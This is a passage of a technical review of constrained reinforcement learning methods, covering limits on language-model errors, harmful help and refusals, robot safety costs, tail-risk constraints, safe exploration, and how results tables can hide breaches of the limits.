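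The third test has no safety costs, but it shows the gap between training and test data most clearly. Girgis and colleagues trained three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The reward favoured short answers, and there were separate limits on wrong answers, formatting errors and results that weren't valid integers. The last two limits were 1%. The limit on wrong answers depended on the size of the model, because a small model may be unable to meet a strict limit.

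| Parameters | Order | Wrong answers (limit) | Formatting errors | Invalid integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Combine first | 36.0% (25%) | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| | Normalise first | 28.8% (25%) | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 3 billion | Combine first | 24.9% (10%) | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| | Normalise first | 19.8% (10%) | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 7 billion | Combine first | 26.9% (5%) | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| | Normalise first | 11.3% (5%) | 1.1% | 0.4% |

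Girgis and colleagues report that the models met all three limits on the training set. On the test problems, no model met all three. The researchers call the difference a small shift, which is fair for formatting but not for correctness, since the two larger models gave about twice as many wrong answers as their limits allowed.

Normalising the signals first produced fewer errors of every kind, at every model size, than combining them first. It also made the 7-billion-parameter model's answers more than twice as long (257 tokens against 120), so the model lost reward but gained accuracy, as the limits required. PPO with multipliers did about as well at this size, with 10.9% of its answers wrong.

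### When improving one quality lowers another

A language model can also get worse on one objective while training improves the others. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) calls this cross-objective interference. By its definition, an objective is affected if it falls from its peak by more than noise and by more than 15% of its range while another objective improves.

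They trained models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, using nine established ways of combining rewards and one of their own. The main comparison tested all ten methods on each of three small models. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs used one of two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The other was on the newer Qwen3-1.7B and used a plain weighted sum of the rewards.

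Training on several objectives caused most of the loss in accuracy. The base version of Qwen2.5 ended with an accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone and 0.359 when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

Other tasks showed the same pattern. When a model was trained to write short, working programs, their average length fell from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content.

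To explain the falls, Lu and Jiang prove that a small training step changes objective $m$ by approximately

$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,\,s)\big],$$

where η is the step size, $r_m$ is the objective's own reward and $s$ is the combined score. An objective improves if the answers that score well overall also tend to score well on that objective. Suppose a model alternates between a long, correct but untidy answer and a short, wrong one in neat numbered steps. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins on clarity and conciseness and loses only on accuracy, so training makes it more common.

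This covariance was rarely negative for accuracy in the mathematics runs, even though accuracy fell from its peak, so it doesn't fully explain the decline. The gradient conflict test from the robot tasks would not have detected the problem either, because the cosine similarities between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or positive.

One of the nine methods was a primal-dual method with explicit limits. On an instruction-following test, it had to maximise the share of instructions followed while keeping helpfulness at 0.70 or higher and conciseness at 0.85 or higher.

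| Method | Instructions followed | Helpfulness (at least 0.70) | Conciseness (at least 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.582 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.904 |

The model fine-tuned with the primal-dual method followed more instructions than those trained with the other methods tested, but it exceeded its conciseness limit by a wide margin. The model trained with equal fixed weights met both limits, although that method does not enforce them.

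The way Lu and Jiang measured conciseness may partly explain the shortfall. An answer counts as concise if it is shorter than the average of all answers so far in training. Once answers settle at a steady length, the average approaches that length and only about half of new answers fall below it. The model can then meet a limit of 0.85 only by writing ever shorter answers, but the helpfulness score favors longer ones, up to 150 words. The two limits may therefore have been impossible to meet together for long. The multipliers also started at zero and rose slowly, by less than 0.003 per step at the final shortfall.

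Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. It reduced the loss of accuracy on the mathematics problems from 0.149 to 0.101 at its strongest setting, but didn't stop the summaries from collapsing. COVER enforces no limits, so it doesn't guarantee any particular level of quality.

### Harmful help and needless refusals

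Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, under separate 10% limits on harmful help and on refusals of harmless requests. A limit on harm alone would encourage needless refusals, because a model can avoid giving harmful help by refusing every request. For each answer, a second model estimated the probability of harmful help and the probability of a needless refusal.

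Combining the signals before normalising cancelled the harm multiplier. On a harmful prompt, the reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help. Subtracting the penalty $\lambda p$ gives $1-(1+\lambda)p$, and normalising within the group removes the factor $1+\lambda$. In three runs, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. Harm ended at 10.2%, compared with 8.9% under ordinary GRPO with no limits.

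Normalising each signal separately restores the multiplier's effect. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation does too, and it also preserves the original Lagrangian. With both remedies, however, the scoring model overestimated refusals on harmless training prompts, giving an average probability of 0.18 when the true rate was 0.02. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising even though the model being trained was well within the refusal limit, and the pressure against refusing made the limit on harm less effective.

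Han corrected the scores with a conversion fitted to a few hundred labelled answers. The table gives averages over three random seeds on new prompts.

| Advantages | Limits | Harmful help | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | None | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Each signal normalised first | Uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| | Corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Mean subtracted only | None | 13.1% | 2.3% |
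| | Uncorrected scores | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| | Corrected scores | 6.1% | 4.0% |

With corrected scores, both limits held on new prompts under either remedy. This is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because ordinary GRPO also met both limits without enforcing them. The training prompts were harder because Han had selected harmful requests that the original model only sometimes refused. When the harm limit was tightened to 5%, the model exceeded it on new prompts, with a rate of 6.5%. On a separate benchmark of attacks hidden in images, the model with corrected scores and separate normalisation gave harmful help in 12.8% of cases, which was above the 10% limit but less than half the 28.9% under ordinary GRPO.

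### Limits without retraining the model

Developers can also apply separate limits to a model whose weights they can't change. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an agent's system prompt, the instructions that tell it how to use its tools and complete its tasks. The limits cover problems such as excessive tool use, unnecessary escalation of requests and overlong prompts. In each round, a language model rewrites the best prompts so far, and each limit's multiplier rises or falls depending on how the agent behaves with the new versions.

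A version of CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of three task groups and two models. Methods that used a fixed weighted score, or that ranked prompts without regard to the limits, each met every limit in at most one combination. Dong and colleagues count a limit as met if the average on the evaluation set is within it, and they note that this doesn't guarantee compliance on other inputs.

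One version of CAPO trains the rewriting model with GRPO and combines the scores before normalising them, the order that caused trouble in Constrained GRPO. It still found prompts that met every limit in each group of tasks, probably because the algorithm uses the scores from before normalisation to pick its final prompt from a pool, so a distorted training signal matters less.

*MultiRisk* (2025) enforces limits even later, after a language model has written its answer. It sets a threshold for each of two harmfulness scores and one uncertainty score, and replaces the answer with an abstention if any score is too high. It kept all three risks within their limits across a wide range of limit values. Stricter thresholds make the system less helpful because more people get no answer.

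## What does "satisfied at convergence" leave out?

When researchers report that an agent satisfied its constraints at convergence, they usually mean that each cost, averaged over episodes, was at or under its limit once training had settled. An agent can do this and still have some episodes with very high costs, or have broken every limit many times while it was learning. The claim also covers only the costs and limits the designer chose.

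### Average cost and the worst episodes

Suppose an agent is limited to an average of 25 hazard hits per episode. It incurs 10 hits in 80% of episodes and 80 hits in the other 20%. Its average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24, so it satisfies the limit, even though one episode in five has more than three times that many hits. Trained agents can also have some episodes with costs far above their average. In the *Saute RL* comparison of multiplier updates, the PID agent's 99th-percentile cost was about six times its mean.

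A limit on the average does restrict the tail a little. Because costs can't be negative, an average of at most 25 means at most 31% of episodes can have a cost of 80 or more.

A designer who cares about the worst episodes can limit them directly with a tail-risk constraint. A common choice is to cap conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst 20%. The agent above averages 80 hits over its worst 20% of episodes and 38 over its worst half, so it would fail a CVaR limit of 25 at either level. A chance constraint instead caps the share of episodes that may exceed the limit, for example at 5%.

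Tail-risk constraints can greatly reduce reward. In the four-route example, the best mixture under ordinary limits earns 6.56, and 74% of its runs exceed one of the limits. If the same limits of 25 and 20 apply instead to the average of the worst 10% of runs for each cost, the best policy takes D about 93% of the time, C 4% and B 3%. Only 7% of runs then exceed a limit, but the reward return falls to 4.26, barely more than the 4 the agent would earn by always taking D.

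They also need more data, because an agent that collects 30 episodes per update, as in the Navigation experiment, has only three to estimate the worst 10% from.

The episodes that exceed the limit on one cost may not be the ones that exceed the limit on another. If 5% of episodes exceed the hazard limit and 5% exceed the pillar limit, between 5% and 10% exceed at least one. A designer who wants 95% of episodes to meet both limits has to constrain the share that exceeds at least one, or choose separate allowances that add up to 5%.

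### Staying within the limits during training

Breaches during training do no damage in a simulator, but they matter if a robot learns in a real warehouse. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) study how to keep every policy within its limits from the first update to the last. They use a log barrier, like the one Liu and colleagues tested on tasks with bombs and mines. A smaller weight η on the barrier lets the agent get closer to the limits.

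A large step can jump over a limit despite the barrier, so the algorithm, LB-SGD, computes a cautious estimate of the slack under each limit and shortens its steps as the slack shrinks. For a given accuracy and η, the number of sampled runs it needs grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest slack, so halving that slack requires 16 times as many runs.

Like other log-barrier methods, LB-SGD has to start from a known policy that is strictly under every limit. The proof also requires that, when costs are near their limits, some change in the policy lowers all of them at a rate of at least ℓ. This is harder to satisfy when costs conflict. If two cost gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, the best shared direction lowers each cost at a rate of 0.71. At a cosine similarity of −0.6 the rate is 0.45, and at −1 it is zero, so the guarantee no longer applies.

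Ni and Kamgarpour compare the number of samples that different guarantees require, where ε is the permitted error.

| Guarantee | Algorithm | Samples needed | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess over training is at most ε | NPG-PD | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Average excess over training is zero | C-NPG-PDA | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times |
| Every policy in training meets the limits | LB-SGD | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times |
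| The last policy meets the limits | RPG-PD | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | 16,384 times |

The last three rates omit logarithmic factors. The table isn't a strict ranking, because the rates assume different kinds of policy, and NPG-PD and RPG-PD also need a simulator that can start from any state and action. LB-SGD's guarantee holds with high probability and, like an ordinary limit, applies to the expected cost of each policy, so single episodes can still exceed the limit.

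The full bound for LB-SGD is too large to help plan a training run. With two constraints it contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-34}$, which is $10^{68}$ at a discount factor of 0.99, and halving ℓ multiplies the bound by about 4,000. In a small gridworld, though, LB-SGD stayed within its limits without manual tuning of the step size. Liu and colleagues' method and RPG-PD also stayed within them, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned the step sizes by hand.

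### A safe policy to fall back on

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a different method to achieve zero violation throughout training. It applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, and it can also balance several rewards. The agent starts with a known policy whose costs are also known and strictly below their limits.

In each round, the agent updates a candidate policy using optimistic estimates of rewards and costs, so that it doesn't rule out good policies too early. It then estimates the candidate's costs pessimistically, by adding a margin to the cost of every action and assuming the least favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. The margin for an action halves when the agent has tried it four times as often.

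Before each episode, the agent chooses at random between the candidate and the safe policy. Let $u_i$ be the pessimistic cost of the candidate and $s_i$ the cost of the safe policy. If $u_i$ is above the limit $d_i$, the safe policy needs a probability of at least

$$\frac{u_i-d_i}{u_i-s_i},$$

and the agent uses the largest value that any cost requires.

Suppose the safe policy has 10 hazard hits and 5 pillar hits, while the candidate could have as many as 40 and 25. To meet the hazard limit of 25, the agent must choose the safe policy with probability at least 15/30 = 0.5. The pillar limit of 20 requires only 5/20 = 0.25. The agent therefore runs the safe policy half the time, and its expected costs are at most 25 and 15. At the start, it has to allow for a hit at every step, so in an episode of 1,000 steps it chooses the safe policy 98.5% of the time.

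Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this lottery's expected cost stays within every limit in every round. But in the example, half the episodes follow a candidate that may average 40 hazard hits, so an agent with "zero constraint violation" can still exceed the limit in many episodes.

If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it first runs that policy until it has measured them well enough. This keeps violations at zero but can take a long time. With two costs, 1,000-step episodes and a safe policy that stays 15 hits under each limit, the bound on this phase is about 750,000 episodes (for a 5% chance of failure and 10 million episodes in total). Each Navigation run lasted only 10,000 episodes.

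An agent with no known safe policy has to look for one, and it may break limits during the search. One part of the algorithm searches for policies with a low weighted cost, and another shifts the weight to whichever constraint has the least slack. Once every constraint has built up enough slack, the agent uses a random draw from the policies it has tried as its safe policy. The total violation is then at most the number of episodes in this phase times the largest possible cost, however long training continues. This bound may be very large, because the number of episodes that Li and colleagues show is enough grows with the fourth power of the episode's length.

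At the end of training, the agent combines the policies it has run into one by averaging their occupancy measures. The averaged guarantees of primal-dual methods otherwise require storing every policy and drawing one at random. Suppose one policy reaches a junction in every run and turns left, while another reaches it in a quarter of its runs and turns right. Across the two policies, there are on average 0.5 left turns and 0.125 right turns per run, so the combined policy turns left 80% of the time. Its expected costs are exactly the average of the two policies' costs, so it meets every limit if they both do. Averaging the turning probabilities instead would give 50%, and the costs could then be different. The formula for the combined policy uses the true transition probabilities, which the agent has to learn, so a practical version would introduce some error.

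### How a results table can hide a breach

Suppose researchers train five agents on hazards and pillars, each with a different random seed, and measure their average costs.

| Seed | Hazard cost (limit 25) | Pillar cost (limit 20) | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 15 | Yes |
| 2 | 29 | 13 | No |
| 3 | 21 | 24 | No |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | Yes |
| 5 | 23 | 25 | No |
| Mean | 23.8 | 19 | |

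The mean hazard and pillar costs are both within their limits, and the mean total of 42.8 is below the combined limit of 45. But only two of the five agents meet both limits. Four meet the hazard limit and three meet the pillar limit.

Even the worst normalised cost can hide this, depending on the order of calculation. Averaging each cost over the seeds and then taking the larger ratio gives 0.95, while taking each agent's larger ratio first and then averaging gives 1.09. A paper that reports this measure should state which order it used.

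Averages over tasks or limits can also hide breaches. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) test a method that lets a designer change several limits after training. In their main results, the method's worst normalised cost is below 1 on all ten tasks. A more detailed table covers three robots that follow a circle under three constraints, with five combinations of limits from the training data.

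| Robot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Car | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Drone | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The overall mean is 0.98, but four of the 15 combinations end with a cost over its limit. The car exceeds a limit by 9% in two of its five settings, even though its main result is 0.97.

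Ni and colleagues call the breaches of 1.01 and 1.02 "marginal". Small excesses are hard to judge, because a binding constraint keeps the cost close to its limit, where sampling noise can put the measured value on either side. Noise can also make an unsafe agent look safe, so a result of 0.98 deserves as much doubt as one of 1.02. The agent that has 80 hits in 20% of episodes and 10 in the rest has a true average of 24, but in a test of 20 episodes its measured average would exceed the limit of 25 about 37% of the time. If it had 80 hits in 25% of episodes, its true average would be 27.5, but it would still appear to meet the limit in 41% of such tests.

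Readers need to see every cost next to its own limit, since a total or a single worst ratio doesn't identify the harm responsible. They also need the result for each seed, or at least the range, because a mean under the limit proves little when the spread is as wide as APPO's. Papers most often omit the share of runs that meet all the limits together, which can't be worked out from the separate pass rates. If 80% of runs meet each of three limits, the share that meets all three could be anything from 40% to 80%. The share of single episodes that meet all the limits would show how often the deployed agent breaks at least one.

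### When the limits change after training

A warehouse may tighten its collision limit after an accident, and an agent trained under one fixed set of limits would then normally need retraining. CORMA (Constraint-Routed Decision Mamba) avoids this by taking the limits as input, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent does. Unlike that agent, CORMA learns offline, from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, so it can't cause new harm while it learns.

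CORMA builds on a model called the Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the recent history, the remaining cost budget and a target for the remaining reward. With a limit of 25, the budget starts at 25 and falls to 15 after 10 hits. The designer can change the limit by changing only the starting number. The reward target is difficult to choose because a target that is too high can lead the model to break its limits.

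For each cost, Ni and colleagues train a separate network, called an expert, to predict a suitable reward target. Another network, the router, sets each expert's weight at each moment. CORMA multiplies the weighted predictions together, which gives more influence to experts whose predictions have lower variance. If the hazard expert predicts a return of 10 with a variance of 4, the pillar expert predicts 6 with a variance of 1, and the router weights them equally, the combined prediction has a mean of 6.8. A final network chooses the action from the combined target, the history and all the remaining budgets. It uses Mamba, a type of sequence model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of its input, whereas a Transformer's grows with the square of the length.

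The combined target is a compromise, so it can be higher than the strictest expert recommends. The experts' training could make this worse, because each one learns from the highest-reward episodes among those with a low value of its own cost, regardless of the other costs. Given equal numbers of recorded runs on the four routes, the hazard expert would learn from route B, which earns 8, and the pillar expert from route C, which earns 7. Any compromise between 7 and 8 is higher than 6.56, the most an agent can earn within both limits. The final network may correct for this because it receives both budgets, but its training loss doesn't penalise exceeding them.

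The experiments suggest that the experts help despite this. Ni and colleagues tested nine tasks with limits on collisions or boundary crossings, high speed, and low speed, using combinations of limits absent from the training data. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Mean reward | Mean worst normalised cost | Tasks within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without experts | 85.2 | 1.85 | 0 of 9 |
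| Mamba without experts | 82.1 | 1.48 | 2 of 9 |
| Transformer with experts | 81.9 | 1.20 | 3 of 9 |
| CORMA (Mamba with experts) | 82.4 | 0.97 | 9 of 9 |

CORMA's results on the separate tasks range from 0.94 to 0.99. In another test, Ni and colleagues removed every recorded episode that met all the target limits, so the model couldn't succeed by copying a complete safe episode. CORMA still stayed within its limits on all 12 tasks, with ratios from 0.93 to 0.98.

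However, the unseen limits in the nine-task test were close to familiar ones, at a distance of at most 5%, which Ni and colleagues measured as a root-mean-square relative change. If only one of the three limits changes, that permits a change of up to 8.7%, for example from 25 to about 22.8. They also tested distances of up to 15% on the drone task and report that CORMA kept every cost within its limit. Neither test covers a change as large as halving a limit. Some of the new combinations also loosened limits, which makes them easier to meet, and the nine-task results don't separate these from the tightened ones.

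CORMA's results on the car task are also odd. It exceeded two of the five familiar combinations of limits by 9%, but met all the unseen ones, with a ratio of 0.97. The unseen result is a single figure for the whole task, so, like the main results, it may hide breaches.

### Costs that nobody specified

All these guarantees and measurements apply only to the costs the designer listed. A harm that nobody listed has no multiplier and no penalty, so it doesn't affect training, just as pillar hits didn't affect the training of the hazards-only agent in Navigation.

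Limits on the listed costs can even increase an unlisted one. Suppose the four-route task has a fifth route, E, which earns 7.5 with 25 hazard hits and 20 pillar hits. Unlike the other routes, E also scratches the floor, 30 times per run, and nobody has defined a cost for scratches. With no limits, the agent always takes A and never scratches the floor. With limits on hazards and pillars, its best policy is to take E every time, so it scratches the floor in every run. It would still pass a tail-risk constraint and every check on the separate costs and seeds, because every episode meets both limits exactly.

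Zhang and colleagues were counting pillar hits anyway, so they could see that the hazards-only agent in Navigation breached the pillar limit. An unlisted harm may have no such count. Designers can reduce this risk by recording more than they constrain, such as the robot's full path and every contact it makes. If someone later thinks of floor damage, they can calculate it from the saved episodes and compare the constrained agent with an unconstrained one. A harm that rises when the other limits come into force is a strong candidate for its own limit.
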